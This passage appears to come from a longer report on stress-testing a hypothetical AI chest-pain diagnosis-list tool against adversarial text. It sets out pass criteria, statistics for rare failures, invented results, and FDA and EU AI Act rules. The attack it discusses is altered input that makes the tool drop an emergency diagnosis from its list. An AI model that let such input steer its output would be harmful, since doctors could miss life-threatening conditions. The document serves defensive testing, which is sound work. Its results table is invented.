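7. Choose the measures. The mismatch count is the set measure and average overlap is the rank measure. The testers also record how often the reference diagnosis is listed, and for how many patients the emergency is missing from at least three of the five lists.
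8. Calculate the intervals. For the averages, the testers resample whole patients. For lost emergencies, they use the exact calculation described below.
9. Set the pass criterion. The tool must meet all four limits in the results table. For the three averages, the worse end of the 95% interval must be within the limit.

The screening step makes it harder for a bad tool to pass, because an attack can't remove pulmonary embolism from the list if the tool never includes it. If the testers screen 360 patients to find 300 who qualify, they should report that the tool didn't reliably list the emergency for the other 60, even without an attack.

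These are the invented results:

| | Unaltered | Harmless addition | Attack | Limit for attack compared with harmless addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch count against unaltered lists | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.80 | Rise of less than 0.50 |
| Average overlap with unaltered lists | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 | Fall of less than 0.10 |
| Lists with the reference diagnosis | 88% | 87% | 85% | Fall of less than 5 points |
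| Patients whose emergency is missing from most lists | 0 | 0 | 2 | None under attack |

The attack adds 0.25 mismatches compared with the harmless addition (95% interval 0.18 to 0.32). Average overlap falls by 0.05 (0.03 to 0.07), and the share of lists that include the reference diagnosis falls by 2 percentage points (0.3 to 3.7). All three results are within their limits, but the tool fails because the emergency diagnosis dropped off two patients' lists.

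Counting an emergency as lost only when it is missing from most of the lists guards against chance variation. But under this rule, an attack that removes the emergency from two lists out of five doesn't count, even though a doctor who saw either of those lists would not be reminded of the emergency. The testers should therefore also report the share of lists produced under attack that omit it.

If the developer then changes the tool to fix those two cases, the next test needs new patients, because passing on the original 300 might show only that the fix works for those patients. Pan and colleagues recommend an automatic retest whenever a model changes. Their robustness test cost about $8 to $12 in model fees per 100 exam questions, so clinicians' time would probably be a hospital's main expense.

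### How many cases a rare failure needs

Even if no patient had lost an emergency diagnosis, the hospital couldn't conclude that it never happens. If each case has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is

(1 − p)^n

The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would give no failures only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

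p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 cases, p is 0.99%, or about 1%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases.

| Cases with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At a rate of 1%, 5,000 attacked cases could include 50 in which an emergency diagnosis drops off the list. Many published tests of diagnosis lists use 50 to 100 cases, which is enough to detect a large average change but not to rule out a rare and dangerous one.

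This calculation gives only an upper limit. Pan and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which also give a lower limit. With no failures in 300 cases, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.3%.

The cases also have to be independent. Five altered versions for each of 60 patients make 300 tests, but if one version works on a patient, the others probably will too. In the worst case, the test has only 60 independent results, and the failure rate could be as high as 4.9%.

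Requiring zero failures can also reject a fairly safe tool. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 300 cases is 26%. The hospital could instead test 628 cases and allow two failures. Passing that test would also show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1%, and the same tool would pass 97% of the time instead of 74%. The hospital has to choose this rule in advance, because adding cases after a failure would make the test easier to pass.

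In the invented test, two failures in 300 cases give a measured rate of 0.7%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.1%.

Matching errors make the limit less certain. If the matcher detects only 90% of lost emergencies, finding none in 300 cases allows a true rate of 1.1%. For more common failures, testers can correct the measured rate with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Pan and colleagues used for false medical statements:

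corrected rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the program wrongly counts as failures. If the measured rate is 6%, the false alarm rate 2% and the detection rate 90%, the corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 4.5%. The correction depends on good estimates of both the false alarm rate and the detection rate, so uncertainty about them should widen the final interval.

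### What regulators ask for

FDA issued its current guidance on January 29, 2026, replacing a version from January 6. The guidance is nonbinding and explains which decision support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. To do so, the software must meet four criteria:

- It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
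- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently.

A prioritized list of diagnostic options can meet the third criterion. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the 2022 guidance interpreted this criterion as requiring a list of options. Under the revised guidance, FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements when software gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the change "a bit confusing" because both versions say that software fails the criterion if it gives a specific diagnostic output.

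One of the FDA's examples is a tool that shows several diagnoses, or only one when the alternatives are highly improbable. This complicates an attack test because altered text could make the tool replace a list of five diagnoses with one. The tester should then count the other four as lost and report how often the list shrank.

The hypothetical chest-pain tool would probably be a device even though it shows a list. The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. Its examples of devices include software that identifies possible heart attacks from reported electrocardiogram findings and blood tests.

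FDA recommends that developers of software that doesn't count as a medical device describe their validation studies and have the software flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input. Such warnings might help a doctor notice some altered text. The guidance doesn't include a measure of list stability or a limit on how much a list may change. It also doesn't cover the detailed requirements for software that does count as a device.

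The EU's AI Act addresses attacks more directly. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and covers threats including inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't specify a measure of list stability either, so a developer would still have to choose and justify the cutoff, the measures and the pass criterion.
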